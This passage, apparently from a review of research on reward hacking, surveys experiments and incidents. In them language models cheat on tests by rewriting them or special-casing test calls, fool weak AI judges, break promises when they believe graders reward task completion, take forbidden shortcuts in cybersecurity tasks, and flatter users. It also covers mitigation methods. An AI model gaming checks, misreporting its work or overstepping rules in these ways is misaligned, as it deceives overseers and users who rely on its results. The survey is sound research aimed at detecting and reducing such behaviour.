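σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, 100,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and ten million support 4.9. Optimising beyond a KL divergence of about 7.6 in the first case, or 12.2 in the second, cannot raise this limit. A hundred times as much data therefore justifies less than twice as much optimisation.

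Aouad and colleagues tested the form of this rule using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. The bound levels off, so it explains why extra optimisation stops helping but not why true quality sometimes falls.

Some experiments support the finding about policy size. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training language models of three sizes, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on medical prompts, with a weak AI verifier checking their answers against lists of criteria. At the first checkpoint, a panel of reference judges rejected about 39 per cent of the credit the verifier had newly given. This share rose by about 25 percentage points during training at all three sizes. The panel still rated the larger models' answers as better.

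*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared the effect of the policy with that of the judge. Two small language models solved school mathematics problems, and AI judges rewarded them without seeing the correct answers. In one solution that a judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted before training and late in training, at a threshold at which it initially accepted 80 per cent of correct answers.

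| Judge's parameters | Policy with 0.5 billion parameters | Policy with 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% → 99% | 56% → 98% |
| 3 billion | 27% → 86% | 36% → 78% |
| 7 billion | 16% → 47% | 22% → 54% |

A better judge made a large difference, but the larger policy was not consistently better at fooling the judge. Under the weaker judges, accuracy on new problems eventually fell, in one case from 33 to 9 per cent. Size does not reliably predict a judge's quality, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three model families differed widely in how much the policy could fool them. When Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward, the larger policy's accuracy rose by about five percentage points, but the smaller policy's did not clearly improve, so the judges were not the only reason the smaller policy had failed to improve.

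*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a less reassuring pattern in creative writing. The researchers trained policies with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters on the verdicts of AI judges, and rated the stories with a larger judge trained on readers' votes. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the largest policy reached the highest peak rating but began to decline near step 130. The policy with 4 billion parameters began to decline near step 320, and the smaller ones only near the end of training. These figures count training steps rather than KL divergence, so the largest policy may have reached the same divergence in fewer steps. The earlier decline still matters to developers who train for a fixed number of steps.

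Raychev and colleagues also cast doubt on Gao and colleagues' suggestion, based on weak evidence, that reward models with equal error on test data withstand optimisation equally well. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the less accurate judge reached a higher peak. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

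### Tests that contradict the task

The experiments above train an agent on the flawed objective. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) instead gives language models that are already trained programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. The instructions represent the true objective and the tests represent the proxy. A solution that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so the share of tasks a model passes is its cheating rate.

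They altered tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults in real software projects. One LiveCodeBench task is to write a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with k = 3, the right answer is 2, for the numbers 12 and 18. In the *one-off* version, a single expected result is wrong, which here means the test requires 3. In the *conflicting* version, two tests require different results for the same input, so no consistent program can pass both.

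The prompts included instructions not to modify the tests and to stop and explain if the models found a faulty one. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 per cent. The models cheated far less on the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of the one-off versions.

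Some models rewrote the test. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected result, or that counted the test's calls to a function and changed the answer on the second call. GPT-5 once created a value that counted as equal to any piece of text, so two contradictory checks both passed.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models, meaning those that score higher on the original benchmark, generally cheat more. However, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. Released models also differ in their training data, reward and safety training, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of capability.

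The wording of the instructions affected cheating rates more than most differences between models did. GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks under one of the looser prompts and 1 per cent under the strictest, which told it to stop if a test was flawed. The strictest prompt reduced o3's rate from above 85 per cent to 33. On SWE-bench, letting models hand the problem to a person reduced GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Many of these models could therefore follow the intended objective when the instructions made clear what to do about a conflict, so a high cheating rate does not show that a model would cheat whenever it could.

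The experiment also offers some evidence about tools. Zhong and colleagues ran the SWE-bench tasks with two set-ups. In the simple one, the model could only issue commands. The fuller one added tools for editing files and running code, and it raised both honest performance and cheating. This comparison resembles Wang and Huang's proposed test of their theory, but it covers only two set-ups, which differ in more than the number of tools. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the models cheated more with tools because much of their training had used similar ones.

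Models also cheated more on tasks that were easier in their original form. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even taking a shortcut on a hard task may require understanding the software well. If so, the cheating rate measures ability as well as willingness, and a weak model's low rate may mean only that it could not find a way to cheat.

### What the model believes its grader wants

A model can pass every test honestly because its goal is to do the task, or because it expects honest work to earn the highest score. These motives can't be told apart as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, just as two reward functions can't be told apart when they have the same best policy. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a way to distinguish them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer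 and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

One study examined four versions of o3, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that aimed to increase capability and included no safety training. Reading a model's written reasoning was not enough, because a model can act on a belief it does not write down. OpenAI had also found that, by the end of such training, reasoning about oversight was sometimes so elaborate that researchers could not tell whether the model thought it was in training.

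The method tests whether changing a model's beliefs about what different parties prefer changes its behaviour. The researchers generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing these preferences. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy was more likely than the second to use the style described to it as the grader's preference, they counted the difference as reward-seeking. The documents gave the two parties opposite preferences because a model that learned only of the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

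The researchers repeated this for three harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, and for every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. That required 36 trained copies of each saved version. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose from the earliest version to the latest. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so a growing responsiveness to documents of any kind does not fully explain the rise. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some of the others.

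A further experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then could not complete its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
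| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Switching the grader's preferences changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early version of the model and about 68 in the late one. The late version already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task therefore made it no less honest, while the opposite belief made it much more honest. Honesty that depends on the grader's approval may disappear when nobody is grading. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

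Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies were already known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models in a way that taught them to cheat by editing the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preference on one style choice was 33 percentage points in the original version and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In the second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The method was less successful with a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

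The rise in reward-seeking was observed in one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and safety training might have changed the result. The measurement also does not establish why the model cared about the grader. It does not distinguish a schemer that pleases its grader to avoid modification from a model that values approval for its own sake.

### What "more capable" means

These results conflict less when grouped by how the agents became stronger. The evidence is most consistent for optimising the same system further against the same proxy, which often helps at first and then does harm, as the theory of early stopping predicts. Results for larger networks are mixed, possibly because size matters when an exploit requires skill that a small network lacks. Holding a car back at the right moment may require such skill, but a language model with only half a billion parameters can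 already write a fluent solution that ends with a wrong sum.

Experiments that give an agent finer control or extra tools come closest to testing a larger space of outcomes, because they widen what the agent can do. There are few of them, they make only small changes, and none gives an agent steadily more tools while holding everything else constant. Improving general skill is a different kind of change, because a model that programs better may also understand its instructions better. The exceptions among the Claude models also show that training can reduce cheating while skill improves. The study of o3 tracked a change in what a model responds to, which might not show up at all in a test of its skill.

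Artificial tasks also limit what these experiments can establish. The researchers built the conflict between proxy and true objective into each task, so the results cannot show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use. The worst possible outcome was a stuck car or a false report in a test environment, which is little evidence of how much damage a similar failure could do elsewhere. A model may also notice that the task is artificial. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice. This would have passed as good behaviour in a test, although the model was still seeking the graders' reward.

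## Experiments that improve the objective or limit the optimisation

A system can use an objective without taking it literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treated the reward function that a designer writes as evidence about the true objective. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer doesn't consider lava, so the reward function gives no sensible value for it. If the robot later meets lava and takes the reward function literally, it may drive in.

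The method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. Let w be a candidate for the true weights of a route's features, such as the number of squares of dirt, grass and lava. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote, and φ̃ the average features of the routes that a robot following w̃ takes in the designer's environment. The probability of each candidate, given what the designer wrote, is then proportional to

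P(w) exp(β w·φ̃)/Z(w).

P(w) is the candidate's prior probability, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward function the designer could have written. Dividing by it prevents a candidate from gaining probability just by giving every route a high value.

For example, suppose the designer could write only two reward functions. One sends the robot along six squares of dirt, and the other sends it along a shortcut of two dirt squares and two grass squares. Every square carries a penalty of 1, and grass may or may not carry an extra penalty of 2. If it does, the routes are worth −6 and −8, and a designer with β = 1 writes the first reward function 88 per cent of the time. If it does not, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the designer writes the first one only 12 per cent of the time. A robot that considered both cases equally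 likely and then received the first reward function would be 88 per cent sure that grass carries the extra penalty. It would learn nothing about lava, because no route in the designer's environment crosses any.

The robot also has to act on its uncertainty. Suppose a square of dirt is worth −1 and, as far as the robot knows, a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. A direct route crosses four squares of dirt and two of lava, while a detour crosses ten of dirt. The direct route is better on average, at −4 compared with −10, but its worst case is −24, so a robot that compares worst cases takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this kind of worst-case planning. They point out that it also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot could ask the designer about them.

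In the simulations, the designer's maps had no lava, but the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that optimised the reward as written, even when the robots received only 50 numerical measurements of each square and no label for lava. All the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target.

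The designer no longer has to foresee lava in particular, which removes many possible errors. But the method still fails if no candidate comes close to the true objective. For instance, if the robot represented terrain only by its amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of those amounts would express what the designer wants.

Worst-case planning also needs a point of comparison. If the designer measures every value relative to one action, that action is worth zero under every candidate objective, and the robot will choose it unless another action is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing each route with average behaviour in the designer's environment. A robot that is unsure of the objective then tends to act much as it would have in that environment.

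### Staying near familiar states

Designers usually choose a proxy because it works for ordinary behaviour. Average speed, for example, is a good measure of smooth traffic as long as cars drive roughly as people do. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan therefore penalise a system for moving away from a base policy, such as a model of human driving.

The usual KL penalty compares the actions that the two policies choose. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy reaches each state and what it does there, because small differences in actions can add up. In the glucose task, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step, so that its actions look almost the same but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

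A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose each decision moves a reading up or down by one unit. The base policy chooses each direction half the time, and a second policy chooses down 55 per cent of the time. The KL divergence between their choices is only 0.005 per decision. With a decision every five minutes, the second policy lowers the reading by an average of 288 units over ten days, while the base policy typically moves it about 54 units in either direction. Comparing states matters for agents that take many steps, but makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single answer.

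Laidlaw and colleagues also replace the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which is the average under the trained policy of

μ/μ₀ − 1,

where μ and μ₀ are how often the trained and base policies reach a given state and take a given action there. This penalises large increases in rare behaviour much more heavily. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a policy that made a rare error 100,000 times as common had a KL divergence of about 0.01. Its χ² divergence is about 100.

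Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true reward under the base policy, and let g be the trained policy's gain in proxy reward. If both rewards are in units of their standard deviation under the base policy, the gain in true reward is at least

(g − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r,

provided that the trained policy does nothing that the base policy never does. With r = 0.8, g = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.25. With g = 1 and χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward might fall.

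The table shows the median true reward in five tasks, where higher is better. In the tomato task, a robot waters plants in a small grid, and the proxy gives a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered. The glucose task reverses Pan and colleagues' version, so the proxy is the cost of insulin and the true objective is the patient's health. In the language-model task, a larger reward model supplies the true reward.

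| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | Not tested |

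Training without a penalty made every system worse than its base policy, while training with the χ² penalty improved every system. The penalised systems achieved 84 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic task, 86 per cent in the glucose task and only 11 per cent in the pandemic task. A good pandemic policy may have to differ more from the base policy than the penalty allows.

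The researchers chose the best strength for each penalty using the true reward, which designers cannot do in practice. However, the χ² penalty on states worked reasonably well over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions. It discourages the system from reaching the proxy's errors outside ordinary behaviour, but it does not correct any errors, so those within ordinary behaviour remain easy to exploit.

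### Training for the worst plausible reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng train a policy for the worst true reward that is consistent with a given correlation r. Any such reward is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the proxy under the base policy. The worst possible error has an exact formula, which guarantees a gain in true reward of at least

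rg − √((1 − r²)(χ² − g²)).

This raises the guaranteed gain in the example from 0.25 to 0.28. However, both formulas guarantee an improvement under the same condition, that g is greater than √((1 − r²)χ²).

The next table compares this method with the χ² penalty. The worst-case columns are in standard deviations, with the base policy at zero. They exclude states the base policy never reached, because the correlation provides no information about those states and the loss there could be unlimited.

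| Task | True reward: base policy | True reward: χ² penalty | True reward: worst-case training | Worst case: χ² penalty | Worst case: worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
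| Language model | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Worst-case training gave a better worst case in all five tasks, but a lower true reward than the χ² penalty in three of them. In the pandemic task, the χ² penalty did worse than the base policy, contrary to the original result.

All the worst-case scores are negative, so each trained policy does worse than the base policy on at least one reward in the set. The base policy scores zero, which beats every trained policy on the measure that the new method is designed to raise. The true reward still improved because the true rewards were much less unfavourable to the trained policies than the worst rewards in the set.

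A smaller set of possible rewards gives a more useful guarantee. Liu and colleagues also trained policies on the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of features that appear in the proxy. The worst-case reward within this set was positive, at 0.20 standard deviations for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic, and the policies earned a higher true reward than those trained with the larger set. When they measured the worst case using the features of the true reward, some of which the proxy had left out, it fell to −0.12 and −0.17. As with learning from examples, narrowing the class of objectives helps only if the class still includes the features that matter.

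Designers also have to choose r. In the tomato task, values from 0.2 to 0.6 led to true rewards between 6.7 and 8.2, above the base policy's 6.0. At 0.1 and from 0.7 upwards, the true reward was about 1 or less, so a poor choice of r can be much worse than not training at all. The researchers selected r by worst-case performance without looking at the true reward, which is more realistic than the earlier method.

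### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another way to handle doubt is to give less weight to rewards on which different estimates disagree. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives each action the score

μ/(1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)),

where μ is the average value estimated by several models, σₘ is the disagreement among those models, and σₕ is the disagreement among human judges. The numbers λ, α and β set the strength of the discount.

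Singha tested the method in small grids containing traps that gave a high proxy reward but counted against the true objective. In a grid of 100 squares with three traps, the method reduced trap visits in the last 100 rounds of training from about 4,290 to 274. On a smaller grid, the true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0 but remained negative.

The human judges were simulated, and one of them gave highly variable scores at the traps, so the judges' disagreement marked the places the system needed to avoid. This was not the only reason the method worked, because using only the disagreement among models reduced trap visits on the smaller grid from about 16 to 4. But judges can agree and still be wrong, as the people rating the robot hand might have been, and the method would then treat their ratings as reliable. Models trained on those ratings could share the error.

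The formula also wrongly rewards uncertainty when an action's value is negative. Suppose one action is certainly worth −3 and scores −3, while another has an estimated value of −10 and uncertainty that makes the denominator 5. The second action scores −2, so the system prefers it. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only for positive values. A designer would need a different rule for choosing among actions with negative values.

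### More detailed criteria

Designers can also add detail to the objective. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for a particular task, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that an AI verifier marks as met. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, guided by a reference answer. They labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

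A rubric can fail because the verifier applies it badly or because it leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined both problems. In the medical training runs described earlier, reference judges rejected more than a third of the weak verifier's newly given credit, and that share grew. With a stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak verifier eventually lost a quarter of its improvement, while the model trained with the stronger verifier kept improving.

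Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points an answer only implied, or accepted a related point instead of the required one. The weaker verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes. The better verifier therefore left fewer errors to exploit but did not eliminate any kind of error.

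The stronger verifier also did not fix the rubric's omissions. Even with this verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who assessed overall quality without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. For example, a rubric might give five points for advising emergency care and one point for each of five possible causes. An answer that advises emergency care and names two causes would score 0.7. Adding the other three causes and two false statements would raise the score to 1, because no criterion penalises the false statements.

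The same researchers found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting better judges. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, and measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This gap normally shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four of their main training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the reference judges' scores peaked. The training verifier's scores kept rising until the end or nearly the end, so they would have given no useful warning. But because the gap depends on the rubric, it cannot be used to find what the rubric omits.

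Code can check some criteria more strictly than an AI judge can. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a system that uses code to check criteria such as whether an answer gives the right option letter or time, and an AI judge for criteria that require understanding language. This prevents the model from being rewarded for a wrong letter that a lenient judge would accept, but the criteria that are hardest to define still depend on a judge.

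Detailed criteria also improve some qualities more than others. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on instructions with an average of about seven criteria each, written by experts. It reports the largest gains in style, phrasing and format, while the model still failed some criteria about content and facts. Results on a different set of instructions improved slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

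Longer rubrics take more computation, since the verifier has to judge more criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by having the verifier judge only some of the criteria and treating its verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the method scored 1.7 points higher on average than a standard training method, and between 2.8 and 5.6 points higher on difficult medical and scientific criteria. It assumes that better answers are more likely to meet each criterion. A criterion covering a rare danger unrelated to the answer's general quality would not fit this assumption, so leaving it out could let the danger go undetected.

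### Clearer instructions

Rewording an instruction takes much less work than retraining a model. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model played chess against a strong program. The instructions said that the test measured "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. They did not mention or prohibit a chess engine that was available on the computer. The model used the engine in all 20 runs, winning 19 games and drawing one, and did not disclose this in any of its final answers.

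Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. In five runs, the model never used the engine and lost every game. With so few runs, the true rate of engine use could be as high as 45 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, which is still far below the original rate. With "your ability" changed to "your own reasoning" and no separate definition, the model used the engine in one of ten runs.

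Hoang argues that the model may have misunderstood an ambiguous instruction instead of knowingly breaking a rule. The model did not mention the engine, but this is only weak evidence against Hoang's explanation, since a model that considered the engine a legitimate tool might not have mentioned it either. The losses are not a drawback of the new wording, because the test was meant to measure the model's own chess skill.

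A commenter on the post objects that users need to know the right wording before they give an instruction. Hoang already knew what had gone wrong and tried 41 versions, three times each, before testing the five most promising further. Even among those five, the model used the engine in three of ten runs when the definition was "Your own knowledge", but never when it was "Your own reasoning".

A larger study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), tested explicit prohibitions. The researchers gave 23 cybersecurity puzzles to each of 22 models from seven companies. A model could solve a puzzle by finding and exploiting a weakness, or take a shortcut by looking up a published solution or searching the test environment for the answer. One version of the instructions had no rule about shortcuts, and another prohibited them. The strictest version listed the prohibited actions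 in detail and warned that monitors were watching and that any violation would mean automatic failure. The researchers checked every run for shortcuts using an AI judge, a computer program and human review.

| Instructions | Runs with an attempted shortcut | Puzzles passed | Puzzles passed without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Plain prohibition | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
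| Detailed prohibition and warning | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

The second row leaves out one model that made no real attempt under those instructions. Compared with having no rule, the strictest instructions lowered the apparent pass rate by about five percentage points but raised the rate of honest solutions by about eight, so some models that would otherwise have taken a shortcut could evidently solve the puzzle without one. The researchers found no systematic relationship between a model's skill and how often it attempted shortcuts.

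The prohibitions worked much better against looking up solutions than against searching the test environment. Between the first and last versions of the instructions, the number of runs with lookups fell from 161 to 25, while the number with searches rose from 15 to 20. That rise is small enough to be chance, but seven models that never searched the environment without a rule did so under the strictest instructions. Eight models still passed at least one puzzle by taking a shortcut. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore recommend blocking shortcuts in the environment as well as prohibiting them.

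Ambiguity cannot explain all the remaining violations, because in seven cases under the strictest instructions, a model referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. It is also unclear why the strictest version worked better than the plain prohibition, since it added both a detailed list and a threat of failure. Højmark and colleagues found that a late version of o3 kept its promises much more often when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty. The threat might also work by changing what a model expects to score well, in which case its effect could disappear when the model does not expect anyone to check. Testing the detailed list without the threat would help show whether the detail or the threat made the difference.

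## Evidence from released models and collected cases

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers built the flaw into the task. Other evidence comes from failures that nobody planned. In 2020, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind described a collection of systems that had met their stated objective in an unwanted way. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for MIRI, retells some of these cases. In one, a simulated body that was supposed to learn to walk instead used a fault in the simulator to slide along the ground.

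Krakovna also worked on *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna and colleagues), which presents 26 cases from the work of over 100 researchers. In one, an agent made its video-game character hallucinate, which gave a false appearance of success. The collection also includes surprises that were not failures, so unexpected behaviour alone does not show that an objective was wrong. For example, when the Go program AlphaGo played its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped to win the game.

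Rogero also describes models that were supposed to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero counts this as reward hacking, but the training rewarded correct diagnoses, so the case is closer to that of the agent that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

These cases show that such failures happen in very different kinds of system. They don't show how often, because nobody counted the projects in which nothing surprising happened, so twenty-six cases could have come from a hundred projects or a million. Dharna and colleagues left out most staged tests of manipulative behaviour, which makes their cases better evidence about ordinary research, but they still chose cases because they were surprising.

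A much larger collection has the same limitation. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 complaints about AI agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, and describes them as "Reports, not verified events". An AI classifier labelled 217 of the complaints, or 6 per cent, as reward hacking. The share of agents' tasks that involve reward hacking could be far lower, because people seldom post about an agent that worked, or higher, because users miss some failures.

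Estimating a rate requires examining a defined set of runs, including the ones that went well. Rogero cites one such study, in which the research organisation Transluce read transcripts of people using coding agents in their own work. Nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts contained severe cases of an agent overstating its success or weakening the checks on its work.

### The update that flattered users

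On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

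According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory of users, and introduced fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

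Two changes to a reward can each be harmless alone but harmful together. Suppose, in an invented example, that an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If the total reward is the primary score plus w times the rating, the flattering answer wins once w is above 0.5. Raising w from 0 to 0.3 leaves the honest answer ahead, but raising it by another 0.3 puts the flattering one ahead. Pan and colleagues would call this misweighting.

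OpenAI had tested the update in three ways before releasing it. Automated tests gave generally good results, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI had already instructed models to avoid flattery in its published specification. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judged this trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just started using as a reward in training, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing problems with those ratings. Finally, some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later described the release as the wrong call.

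An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. Short-term ratings don't capture the harm when a user enjoys a flattering answer today but is worse off for it next month. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for flattery before each release and treat bad behaviour as a reason to stop a release.

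OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed. The case is also weak evidence about capability, because the behaviour changed after OpenAI changed the objective of an existing model.

Rogero describes a milder case from 2026. OpenAI had built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, but the reward model also happened to score answers higher if they mentioned creatures such as goblins. Models trained with it began to mention goblins. OpenAI then used some of their answers to train new models, which also began to mention goblins, so an error in a reward can affect later models even after the reward is no longer used.

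### Counting attempts in cybersecurity tests

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of how often these models cheat. The tasks required a model to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, within rules about what it could attack. AISI counted an action as cheating if it broke a rule or went beyond the scope of the task to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. Another AI model read the full record of each run and flagged any attempts to cheat.

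*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models attempted to cheat. AISI examined 475 runs per model, and the share with an attempt ranged from 7.8 per cent (37 runs) to 14.1 per cent (67 runs). If the runs were independent, each rate would be uncertain by two or three percentage points, so the difference between the highest and lowest rates is probably more than chance. The order of the models in between is not reliable.

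AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its monitor misses some attempts. Common forms of cheating were searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems other than the target. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules. Often they had not written about the cheating in their reasoning either. However, Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found explicit reasoning about the exploit in 72 per cent of cases, so how much the written reasoning reveals seems to depend on the models and the tasks.

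A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert but caused no damage. People also assign impossible tasks in ordinary work, sometimes without knowing that they are impossible.

Whether cheating is measured as a share of all runs or only of successful ones can matter as much as the choice of model. When Kouremetis and colleagues gave models no rule about shortcuts, the models used one to pass in 15.4 per cent of all runs, which made up 37.1 per cent of passes. Earlier audits of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, found much less cheating. The US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3 per cent of its logs, and another audit found it in 3.4 per cent of successful runs. The newer rates may be higher because the models or instructions differed, or because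 the search was more thorough.

AISI found no clear trend in cheating as capability increased. It concluded that how a developer trains a model, including any alignment training, substantially affects cheating.

### When cheating distorts the measure of skill

Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the time people need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. For example, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes and training a robust image model takes about four hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

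METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts.

| How cheating attempts count | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
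| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

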